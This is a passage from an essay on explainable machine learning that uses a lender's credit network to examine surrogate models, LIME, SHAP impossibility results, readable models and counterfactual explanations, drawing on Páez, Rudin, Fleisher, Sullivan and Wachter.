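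Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this problem and a related one they call curvature. In an example they borrow from Miller, someone believes that a six-legged creature with four wings is a bee. If she hears that it has three wings, she won't change her mind, since it may have lost one, but if she hears that it has two, she may well decide it is a fly. A single weight per wing can't represent both reactions.

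To check whether LIME finds what a model relies on, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two types of classifier on book and DVD reviews. Each classifier used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but both types of classifier were simpler than a large network. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if *f* is highly non-linear even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is on the altered versions and showing that estimate to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also argues that LIME's explanations involve sources of uncertainty that people shouldn't overlook.

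### Fit, stated limits and comprehensibility

Páez thinks an approximation model is appropriate if it fits the target model well enough in accuracy and reliability, comes with enough information about its limitations, and is comprehensible enough to its intended users. He doesn't say how close the fit must be, which is reasonable because that depends on the purpose. A fidelity of 93% might be fine for training new loan officers but far too low for a regulator who cares about the self-employed.

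The condition about limitations draws on Mittelstadt and colleagues, who say that to trust an approximation, a person must know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Someone who doesn't know the limits of a local approximation will find it incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that XAI researchers generally avoided testing approximation models and describing the cases they cover.

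They also borrow a way of describing a model's limits from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished properties that a model is known to share with its target, properties it is known not to share, and properties for which nobody knows. Applied to the lender's tree, the developer's note to the loan officer might read:

- Matches the network: debt counts more heavily against people with short histories.
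- Doesn't match: the sharp cut-off at three years, and most of what the tree implies about the self-employed.
- Not tested: applicants who have recently moved from abroad.

The last entry is probably the easiest to leave out, since the developer has to think of cases that her data don't contain.

The developer can also limit the cases an approximation covers to make it simpler or more accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between an approximation's simplicity, its accuracy and the range of cases it covers. If the lender declares that the tree isn't for self-employed applicants, its fidelity on the remaining cases rises from 93% to 97% without making it more complicated, but self-employed applicants get no explanation from it.

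A few experiments have compared how comprehensible different formats are. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on a tree with 31 nodes and a rule list, both extracted from the diabetes forest. The students answered significantly more questions correctly with the tree (p = 0.02), even though it was much larger. When asked which parts of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rule list. A rule in such a list applies only if no earlier rule does, and readers seem to lose track of this. In a second task, about a program that balances a pole on a cart, the tree had no significant advantage over a set of rules.

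The students had to say what was true "according to the decision tree", so they could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the forest. Bastani and colleagues checked for this on four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's answers matched the forest's on three.

Páez reports three other experiments. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave 51 graduate business students credit-scoring problems. The students answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in rows or columns, than with binary trees or two kinds of rules. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 100 non-experts judged trees more understandable than rule lists. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 390 participants to challenge the assumption that people are more likely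 to accept simpler sets of rules.

Together these results slightly favour tables and trees over rule lists. The study by Huysmans and colleagues comes closest to the lender's situation, but Páez thinks its use is limited because the formats were extremely simple and the participants were all business students. People's opinion that a format is understandable is also weaker evidence of understanding than their correct answers. The lender would do better to test a table and a tree with a few of its own loan officers than to rely on any of these studies.

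### Toy surrogate models

Páez developed his account of very simple approximation models in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024). In science, a "toy model" is an extremely simple, highly idealised model, such as Schelling's checkerboard, that people can reason with without expecting it to be accurate. A toy surrogate model is a global approximation simple enough for lay people, such as a short rule list or a small tree. Its target is another model rather than a phenomenon in the world, and Páez argues that this distinguishes it from two familiar kinds of idealisation.

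Galilean idealisations are simplifications that scientists make because a problem is too hard to calculate, and which they hope to remove as their methods improve. Nobody hopes to remove the simplifications from the lender's tree, because restoring all the detail would turn it into the network. Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez denies that surrogates do this, because a developer can usually build many equally good surrogates that use different inputs.

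He concludes that comparing a surrogate with its target can't by itself explain why the surrogate is valuable. Its value depends on whether it helps particular people use the target model, manipulate it and reason about what it would do. For this, the surrogate must approximate the target to a reasonable degree, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. These are the first and third of his earlier conditions, but he no longer lists stating the surrogate's limits as a separate condition. This seems like a step backwards, since the loan officer can understand the tree perfectly and still apply it to a self-employed applicant.

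At least one of the three methods Páez uses as examples of toy surrogates isn't a surrogate. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) built short rule lists that predict strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They trained the lists on the medical records of 12,586 patients, 1,786 of whom had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The labels were those strokes, not another model's outputs. They intended the lists as an alternative to CHADS₂, a score doctors already used.

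The study compared its rule lists with random forests and CHADS₂. The rule lists had an AUC of 0.756, random forests 0.774 and CHADS₂ 0.721, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a stroke above one who doesn't. The lists had no target model, so they have no fidelity to measure. Rudin, a co-author of the study, recommends using readable models like these instead of opaque ones. Only the diabetes tree is clearly a surrogate. Páez's second example, a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, seems to be a stand-alone model like the rule lists, since Bastani and colleagues class it with interpretable models that people train on data.

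A developer could still build surrogates with such a method by training it on a target model's outputs, as Bastani and colleagues did with a later rule-list method. So the misclassification doesn't undermine the idea of a toy surrogate, but it weakens one of Páez's arguments. To show that there are many equally good surrogates, he quotes Letham and colleagues, who were writing about models of patients rather than surrogates. He adds that surrogates have no known ground truth to be checked against, but the developer can check them against the network's decisions by running it.

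He is nevertheless right that surrogates vary, and there is better evidence for it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them node by node. With 2,000 artificial inputs per node, an average of only 52% of corresponding nodes used the same test. With 20,000 inputs, 67% did. They prove that with enough inputs, their method converges on a single tree of a given size, but another method could converge on a different one. A loan officer should therefore be careful about telling an applicant that the branch she ended up on is *the* reason for her refusal, since another extracted tree might put her on a different branch.

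Páez thinks patients would benefit most from the diabetes tree, because they could see that less smoking and lower cholesterol affect how the forest classifies them. But the same tree puts some patients in the low-risk group because they have a nail infection, which doesn't protect against diabetes. Páez acknowledges that toy surrogates provide no causal information on their own. The loan applicant is in a better position than the patient, because she wants to change the network's decision, and the tree at least approximates the network.

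### Whether people need an approximation model

Páez argues that understanding an individual decision requires some understanding of the model as a whole, and he concludes that approximation models are *necessary* for understanding individual decisions. Even if he is right about that requirement, a stakeholder needs an approximation model only if she can't get some understanding of the whole model in any other way.

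Stakeholders can also come to understand a model by studying examples. Páez himself lists examples, analogies and tinkering with a system as paths to understanding. He describes a student who learns the rules of logic from textbook examples and gradually becomes able to use them in new situations. A loan officer might learn from 50 well-chosen applications in the same way. She could see pairs of applicants who differ only in their credit history, or prototypes, which are typical cases that represent a larger group. If she can then predict the network's decisions on new applications, it is hard to deny that she understands it to some degree.

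An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before the students saw any explanation, 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same ten images, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

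The explanations clearly helped, which supports Páez's view that approximation models are useful. But 12 students got the right idea from examples alone. Naming snow as a possibility doesn't amount to understanding the classifier, though, and such a simple rule is unusually easy to spot, so examples might work much less well for the lender's network. Páez notes in his later paper that examples may also mislead people. He sets them aside there because philosophers have a separate literature on them, so he doesn't test whether approximation models are still necessary when people have examples.

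The experiment also raises a problem for Páez's view that people need a global understanding of a model before local explanations can help them. The students saw only local explanations, and 25 of them formed a suspicion about how the classifier worked in general. Páez grants in a footnote that developers can infer a model's main features from many local results, although he thinks a global explanation is more systematic.

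He could reply that anyone who learns from examples builds a simplified model in her head. That may be true, but it changes the claim. The loan officer would then need a mental model of the network, which hardly anyone would dispute, and the developer wouldn't have to build her a tree. He could make the same reply about the rule on recent bankruptcy, but that rule describes part of the network's behaviour exactly. If it counted as an approximation model, so would any true generalisation.

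The developer could also analyse the network's internals. Páez's point in *Axe the X in XAI* about interacting inputs is a good reason to expect this to be difficult. But suppose she finds a hidden unit that activates only for applicants with high debt and short histories. When she switches it off, the network approves the refused applicant and similar applicants, while its other decisions stay the same. She would then understand something important about the refusal without having built an approximation model.

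Understanding a single decision in this way would be enough to refute a claim of necessity, even if nobody could do the same for every network. Páez's later paper makes a more defensible claim, that toy surrogates are "perhaps the best epistemic tool available" for many stakeholders. If the applicant isn't self-employed, a small tree or table with its limits written underneath is probably the best tool for a loan officer with two minutes and no training in machine learning.

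## Telling a useful simplification from a misleading one

The decision to refuse the applicant came from the network, not the tree, however carefully the developer records the tree's limits. Rudin thinks this counts against using post hoc explanations for any high-stakes decision. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that was completely faithful to what the network computes would equal the network, and the lender could make its decisions with the explanation alone. If the lender still needs the network, the explanation must be inaccurate for some applicants.

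Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. It is wrong for one person in ten, and if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them. She would have the lender use a model people can read directly.

The lender has a partial answer, because the developer can run the tree and the network on the same application and see whether they agree. If the tree approves a self-employed man whom the network refused, the loan officer knows that the tree doesn't explain his refusal. Rudin's argument also covers only explanations that stand in for the whole model, so it doesn't apply to the true statement that the applicant would have been approved with $3,000 less debt.

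### The charge of rationalisation

Two models can reach the same decision using different variables. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Because of these correlations, a model that uses race can make similar predictions to one that uses age and criminal history.

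The same could happen at the lender. If most applicants with short credit histories have recently moved from abroad, a tree that uses recent immigration could match the network almost as well as one that uses credit history. The loan officer would then give immigrants the wrong reason for their refusals, and running both models on their applications wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Critics therefore call post hoc explanations rationalisations. They resemble the reasons of an official who decides on a hunch and afterwards looks up a regulation that would justify the decision. According to Knoks and Raleigh, Babic and colleagues hold that such explanations are not necessarily the actual reasons behind a network's outputs, or even causally related to them. In their view, people who rely on them get only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the network better. The argument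 runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation model works out its answers in a different way from the target model.
2. It also gives different answers in some cases.
3. A model with both defects probably doesn't give anyone a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations probably don't give anyone a significant degree of understanding.

### Explanations as idealised models

In a 2022 reply, the philosopher Will Fleisher accepted the first two steps but rejected the third, because good scientific models have both defects. Knoks and Raleigh report that, for Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if she accepts information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when somebody changes another, and it can have exceptions.

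A model can be useful even when it departs far from the facts, as biologists' model of food sharing among vampire bats does. A bat that fails to feed one night may get regurgitated blood from another bat. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists model repeated exchanges between two individuals, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, although real bats live in finite populations and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect which traits spread. Biologists leave these facts out because they would make the long-run benefit of returning favours harder to see.

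Fleisher argues that LIME's local linear models idealise a network in the same way, with three benefits. They are simple enough to follow. They show which inputs make no important difference by giving them a weight of zero, much as the ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. They also pick out the patterns a stakeholder cares about, for instance by ignoring very large changes to an application, which the applicant is unlikely to make. Fleisher doesn't claim that these benefits are enough, since a simple model can still be wrong. An explanation also has to predict the network's behaviour well, as a scientific model has to fit its evidence.

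This is a good reply to the claim that false explanations can *never* help, but it works less well as a defence of the zeros in a LIME explanation. LIME limits the number of components an explanation may use, so with a limit of three, the fourth most important input gets a weight of zero, just like an irrelevant one. A physicist who sets molecular attraction to zero knows from other evidence that it hardly matters at low pressure, but the loan officer has no such evidence about the inputs missing from her list.

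Knoks and Raleigh make a similar point about opaque networks in general. Like Fleisher, they see no objection in principle to simplifying them. But an economist who simplifies an economy chooses what to leave out and has some idea of when the omission will matter. People who simplify a network don't know how it transforms its inputs, so they can't easily say what the simplification leaves out.

The developer has an advantage over the economist because she can rerun the network and measure where the tree's outputs differ from the network's, without knowing how the network works internally. But she will find only the differences she looks for, and she hasn't yet looked at people who recently moved from abroad.

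### Checking the credit tree stage by stage

The lender needs a way to tell helpful falsehoods from misleading ones. In *SIDEs* (separating idealisations from deceptive explanations), Emily Sullivan proposes a framework for doing so. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the distortion was later dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, so a falsehood alone doesn't make a model misleading.

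Sullivan's framework has four stages, and an idealisation has to pass each of them and stay consistent from one to the next.

The lender has to say what purpose the explanation serves and which aspects of the network people need to know for it. If a loan officer wants to tell an employed applicant what kind of problem he has, it is acceptable for the tree to misstate exactly how the network penalises short histories. If a regulator asks about the self-employed, the tree already fails at this stage.

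**Idealisation practice.** The lender also needs a method of simplifying and a justification for it. Sullivan tries out Michael Strevens's minimalist idealisation, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. The tree seems meant to do this, since it uses only a few inputs.

**Ideals and rules.** The ideals of minimalist idealisation are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers, and a rule turns them into something the developer can test. Let *b* be the network and *e* the tree. Sullivan considers three rules:

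- Map: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every application *x*.
- Elimination: if the developer removes any of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant to a decision, *b* still makes the same decision.
- Prob: one of the other rules holds for *x* with a probability above some threshold *t*.

The tree fails the map criterion, as almost any approximation would. In a 2019 study that Sullivan cites, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that the best method they tested only approached 85% agreement with the opaque model, and that LIME often did worse.

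With *t* set at 90%, the tree's average fidelity of 93% would pass the probabilistic version of map. But Sullivan states the rule for every *x*, not for the average applicant. If the developer knows that an applicant is self-employed, the probability that the tree agrees with the model is only about 60%, so the tree fails for that applicant. She should therefore calculate the probability for every group she can identify. Sullivan doubts that even 80% is high enough if the aim is to identify causes.

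Elimination can show why the tree fails a self-employed man. Suppose both models refuse him, and the tree's branch mentions only his debt and short history. If the developer changes only his employment status and the network then approves him, his employment status made a difference to the network's decision, and the tree left it out.

The elimination rule has gaps too. An explanation that treats no input as irrelevant passes automatically, so the developer must also require explanations to be simple. Nor does the rule check whether an explanation describes the relevant inputs correctly. For the original applicant, whose debt and credit history did cause her refusal, the tree could pass and still mislead her about closing her oldest card.

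**User-facing explanations.** Unlike physicists, who know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, applicants don't know when the tree does. Sullivan wants the lender to test whether people understand an explanation's purpose and limits. If the loan officer reads the tree's rule to the self-employed man without a warning, the explanation fails at this stage as well. The lender could avoid this by using the tree only for other applicants, but the self-employed man would still need another explanation.

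A counterfactual might be enough for him, since the developer gets it directly from the network. Sullivan argues that counterfactuals are also idealisations, even though each is true, because someone has to choose one from many. If the main reason for a refusal was something the applicant can't change, such as her age, a true statement about $3,000 of debt would hide it. Sullivan accepts such a statement as long as the lender presents it as a recommendation and not as the reason for the refusal. Even a recommendation has to account for how inputs affect one another in the world, as the applicant's closed card showed.

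Sullivan concludes that leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as minimalist idealisations. Her evaluation is qualitative, and she knows of no experiment that tests elimination. The framework also leaves the lender to choose the threshold *t*. Its main advantage over Fleisher's reply is that it sets a standard an explanation can fail to meet.

### When explanations disagree

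As one remedy, Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two models of molecular bonds that make incompatible assumptions. Somebody then has to combine the results, which often conflict. Krishna and colleagues described this in 2022 as "the disagreement problem", and Sullivan counts it among the main criticisms of XAI. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

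Two methods may disagree because they measure different things. SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on game theory, compares an applicant's score with the average score of a comparison group, often a sample of past applicants, and divides the difference among her inputs. The gradient, a simpler method, measures how fast her score changes when one input changes very slightly.

Suppose for a moment that debt is the network's only input, so that SHAP attributes the whole difference to debt. The comparison group has ten people. One owes slightly less than the applicant, one owes slightly more, and eight owe much less. Here are three networks that the lender might have trained, with the probability of approval that each gives:

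| | Owes slightly less | The applicant | Owes slightly more | Each of the other eight | Average of the ten | SHAP value for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Network B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Network C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

Paying off a little debt would raise the applicant's score in network A, lower it in network B and make no difference in network C, but SHAP gives her debt a value of −0.60 in all three. In network C, the gradient for debt is zero, so debt looks irrelevant by that measure even though SHAP makes it look all-important. Both results are correct, because her debt explains why she scores worse than most people, but a small change to it wouldn't help her.

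### What an attribution cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline μ, which is the comparison group:

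Σ Φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from μ

Here Φⱼ is the attribution for input *j*. Some models are a sum of separate effects, one for each input. A method is linear if, for every such model, it gives each input the attribution that input would get if its effect were the whole model.

Suppose the loan officer uses only the attribution for debt to decide whether owing a little less would raise the applicant's score or lower it. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the networks that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that, for any rule she might use,

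specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin, she would get 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The theorem has two conditions:

- The comparison group must include people outside the range of changes that she is asking about.
- The possible models must be varied enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

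The proof works much like the table. The mathematician picks any behaviour near the applicant, then adjusts how the model treats people far from her until the average produces the desired attribution. The mathematician can therefore always construct two models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near her.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, decision trees or counterfactuals. The lender could also avoid it by restricting the network. If the developer prevented the network from penalising anyone for owing less, she would rule out network B, and the loan officer would know that paying off debt can't hurt an application. But networks A and C would remain, so the attribution still wouldn't show whether paying off a little debt would help.

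Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to the objection that a worst case may hardly ever occur in practice. First, they prove that for one family of very simple one-input formulas, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time on average. Second, they ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test cases. They checked how each network actually behaved by varying one input at a time around each case, by up to 10% of the input's range in either direction.

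SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at finding which direction to change an input and at finding which inputs a network was sensitive to. Gradients, LIME and a related local method did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but not all. On images, every method did about as badly as guessing.

SHAP seems never to have been meant to predict the effect of small changes, but people use it for this. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP estimates) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results. Their theorem shows that this inference isn't safe. It also undermines the idea that a zero reliably indicates an irrelevant input.

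One recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times to answer it. For example, someone might ask whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs would move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, so a developer couldn't test every combination. But checking how $3,000 less debt would change the output takes only one run.

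Other impossibility results concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring the whole group instead. The lender could, for example, report one figure for debt and credit history together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one network relies on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and another, equally accurate, relies on the years since her first loan. If the lender replaces one network with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so it can't be stable. The applicant doesn't need stability, because only one network refused her, but she should ask whether the lender will still be using that network when she reapplies.

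### Using a readable model instead

If the lender made its decisions with a short rule list, the loan officer could read out the rule that actually led to the refusal. Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate, calling it a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income or the number of past offences.

Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. This shows that a simple model can match a secret one, but it shows less about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she says it would apparently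 be readable if its owner published it.

Her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid is better evidence on that point. Algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and her team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. The most accurate models they found used few inputs. Letham and colleagues also found only a small gap in their stroke study, with random forests slightly ahead of short rule lists.

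Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. This is one expert's experience, not a survey, and all her evidence is from 2019 or earlier. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disagrees with her more broadly, stating that readable models can't adequately capture many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. That argument covers what doctors should do if opaque models are more accurate, not how often they are. Rudin expects little difference in accuracy between opaque and readable models on data like the lender's.

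Oh defends post hoc explanations differently, by comparing them to readable models. A readable model simplifies the world, just as a post hoc explanation simplifies a model. Oh argues that people who accept readable models despite their errors should be willing to accept post hoc explanations too, provided that the explanations state their limits and survive empirical tests. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within acknowledged limits, but doesn't say how to measure whether the limits are adequate.

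The comparison is reasonable for a scientist who wants to learn about borrowers, because both models can be wrong about them. It works less well for an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her a loan. An explanation of the network can be wrong about whether she would have repaid and about the rule used to refuse her. A readable model can be wrong about whether she would have repaid, but not about the rule, because the model itself applied it.

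Readable models don't remove the need for explanations. *No silver bullet* notes that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argues that such models must also be explained. The physicians could read the nine-input model of consciousness but still struggled to combine its predictions with other evidence. Readable models can also take more work to build, because finding the best short rule list is computationally hard and someone has to know enough about lending to choose meaningful inputs.

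Rudin proposes two rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, because the lender and the regulator would learn how much accuracy they gain from opacity. Suppose the network correctly predicts 900 of 1,000 repayments. If a rule list gets 898 right, the lender has little reason to keep the network. If the list gets only 850 right, some of its 50 extra mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid, and those people might prefer an approval that nobody can fully explain.

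## Deciding whether input–output explanations are enough

If the lender keeps its network, one of the safest things the loan officer can tell the applicant is that the network would have approved her with $3,000 less debt. But this statement covers only the network's inputs and outputs. Páez calls this sort of understanding functional and argues that it falls well short of XAI's goals.

### Three meanings of "functional"

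In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld distinguish functional understanding, which concerns functions, goals and purposes, from mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts, processes and immediate causes. Knowing that an alarm clock beeps to wake its owner is functional understanding. Mechanistic understanding of the same clock would include knowing that it beeps because a circuit connects its buzzer to a power source.

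"Functional" can also mean knowing how a thing's outputs vary with its inputs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes someone who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock, presses a few buttons and predicts a loud noise some hours later. He does this by assuming that the clock works as its designer intended, without working out any physics. But a child could learn which buttons make the noise without knowing why anyone would want it. By contrast, the loan officer usually knows that the lender uses the network to pick out people who will repay, but she may have no idea how it treats a late payment.

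Finally, some philosophers judge whether a person understands something only by what she can do. This is a view about how to recognise understanding, and it applies to understanding of mechanisms as well as purposes. For example, we can test someone's mechanistic understanding of an alarm clock by asking her to mend a broken one.

In his 2019 paper, Páez combines the first two meanings, so that a functional understanding of a decision concerns both the model's purpose and the relation between its inputs and its decisions. But the psychological evidence he cites is about purposes. In a 2014 experiment by Lombrozo and Gwynne, participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckled pattern was caused by a gene and attracted butterflies that help pollinate it. Participants who explained the pattern by the butterflies were more likely than others to extend what they knew about narps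 to another plant that attracts butterflies. Páez infers that functional understanding helps people conclude that similar inputs lead to similar decisions. The experiment doesn't show this, because attracting butterflies is the pattern's purpose, not an input.

Páez also concludes that functional understanding is a different kind of understanding, since it has different content, serves different ends and feels different. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld accept all three differences but argue that they show only that people are understanding different things. For example, knowing that you are in danger feels different from knowing that you are safe, but both are knowledge. They tentatively suggest that there may still be a difference in kind, because someone who knows what a clock is for can also judge how well it works, though this wouldn't make functional understanding inferior.

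### Páez's case against functional understanding

Páez says that settling for functional understanding means giving up, to some extent, on explaining why a model does what it does, and that people would then trust the model as they might trust an oracle. This criticism is fair if a loan officer knows only that the network is usually right, but much less fair if the officer knows that the applicant's debt was too high for a two-year credit history, which explains why the network refused her. That explanation leaves out the steps inside the network, but Páez would have to show that every "why" question is about those steps.

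People can learn something about causes even from an explanation by purpose. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe a 2006 experiment in which adults accepted a purpose as the explanation for a feature only if they thought the feature probably wouldn't exist without that purpose. The loan officer might say that the network penalises short histories to avoid defaults. This would be reasonable if the network had learned the penalty because this reduced errors on past loans.

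Páez next argues that a good track record can't support trust on its own, because the data may change and the model may have learned patterns that won't hold in future. He thinks people need an objectual understanding of the model, at least of the part that matters to the decision, to be confident that it hasn't learned such patterns.

He is right about track records, but people can often spot the danger from input–output information. Suppose most of the lender's past borrowers with short histories were students, and it now opens a branch in a town with many recent immigrants. Someone who knows that the network penalizes short histories, and who knows something about immigrants, can see that the penalty may not suit the new applicants without knowing anything about hidden units. Researchers likewise spotted the flaw in the X-ray networks from attribution maps and their knowledge of where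 the images came from.

Páez also worries that designers of functional explanations will oversimplify them to suit users' preferences and expectations. Some evidence suggests that people are easily satisfied by functional explanations. According to Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, adults are more likely to accept scientifically unwarranted explanations that appeal to purpose when they have to answer quickly. The people in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment may have overestimated their understanding of everyday objects because they mistook knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. A loan officer in a hurry might be content to say that the network refused an applicant "to protect the lender from losses", even though the same explanation would apply to every other refusal.

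This is a good reason to avoid explanations that only state a purpose, but the statement about $3,000 isn't one. Approximation models can oversimplify in the same way. Páez wants developers to adapt approximation models to their users too, and he acknowledges that these can falsely assure people that they understand a model.

His argument about responsibility also seems to apply only to relying on track records. Páez says that nobody can decide who is to blame for a harmful and unexpected decision knowing only how accurate the model has been. Suppose the loan officer typed the applicant's debt as $91,000 instead of $19,000 on a later application, and the network refused it. The developer can enter the correct figure, and if the network then approves the application, the typing error caused the refusal. If the network still refuses it, the regulator may want to know who chose the training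 data, who tested the network and who decided to use it. She would find most of this in the lender's records. She would need to look inside the network only in some cases, such as if the developer claimed that nobody could have found a fault there.

Páez's last argument is that people who tinker with the inputs only generalise from a few cases. The strength of their generalisations depends on how many cases they try and how they choose them. An applicant who changes her debt five times has little to go on. A developer can run the network many thousands of times, but even she can't try every possible application. Ten inputs with only five values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. She has to decide which to try and what to infer about the rest. She faces the same problem when she builds an approximation model, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer one.

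### How counterfactual explanations work

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the most influential form of input–output explanation. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand why a model made a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires people to know the model's internal logic.

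The idea comes partly from the theory of knowledge. Suppose a man trusts his neighbour only because she is a Capricorn. It is true that he wouldn't trust her if she had a different star sign, but this describes only his belief, because star signs have nothing to do with being trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation can correctly describe the network's decision without showing anything about who repays loans.

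To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application, *x′*, that is close to the real one, *x*, and gets the desired output, *y′*. If *f* is the network, Wachter and colleagues write the search as:

argmin over *x′*, max over λ, of [ λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) ]

The first part penalizes missing the desired output, and *d* penalizes moving far from the real application. The program solves for *x′* repeatedly, each time increasing λ, the multiplier on the first penalty, until the output is close enough to *y′*. Unlike training, which adjusts a network's weights to fit the examples, this process keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example.

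The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input *k*, is the median distance between that input's values in past cases and their median. Dividing by it makes inputs measured in different units, such as dollars and years, comparable. The formula also tends to favour explanations that change only a few inputs, which are easier to follow.

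Suppose the MAD is $10,000 for debt and two years for credit history, and that one more year of history would also have got the applicant approved. Paying off $3,000 then counts as a change of 3,000/10,000 = 0.3, and waiting a year counts as 1/2 = 0.5, so the program recommends paying off debt. If other people's debts had varied less, with a MAD of $5,000, the same $3,000 would count as 0.6 and the program would recommend waiting, even though the applicant's own situation was the same. The "smallest" change is therefore small compared with how much other people vary, and might still be hard for her to make. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the closest counterfactual may not be the most helpful, and suggest giving people several.

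They tested this on a small network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For each of five students, they looked for changes that would lead to an average prediction. When they measured distance in raw points, some of the results were absurd, including earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grades vary over fewer points than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. With the MAD formula, the students' grades stayed the same. One black student would have received an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

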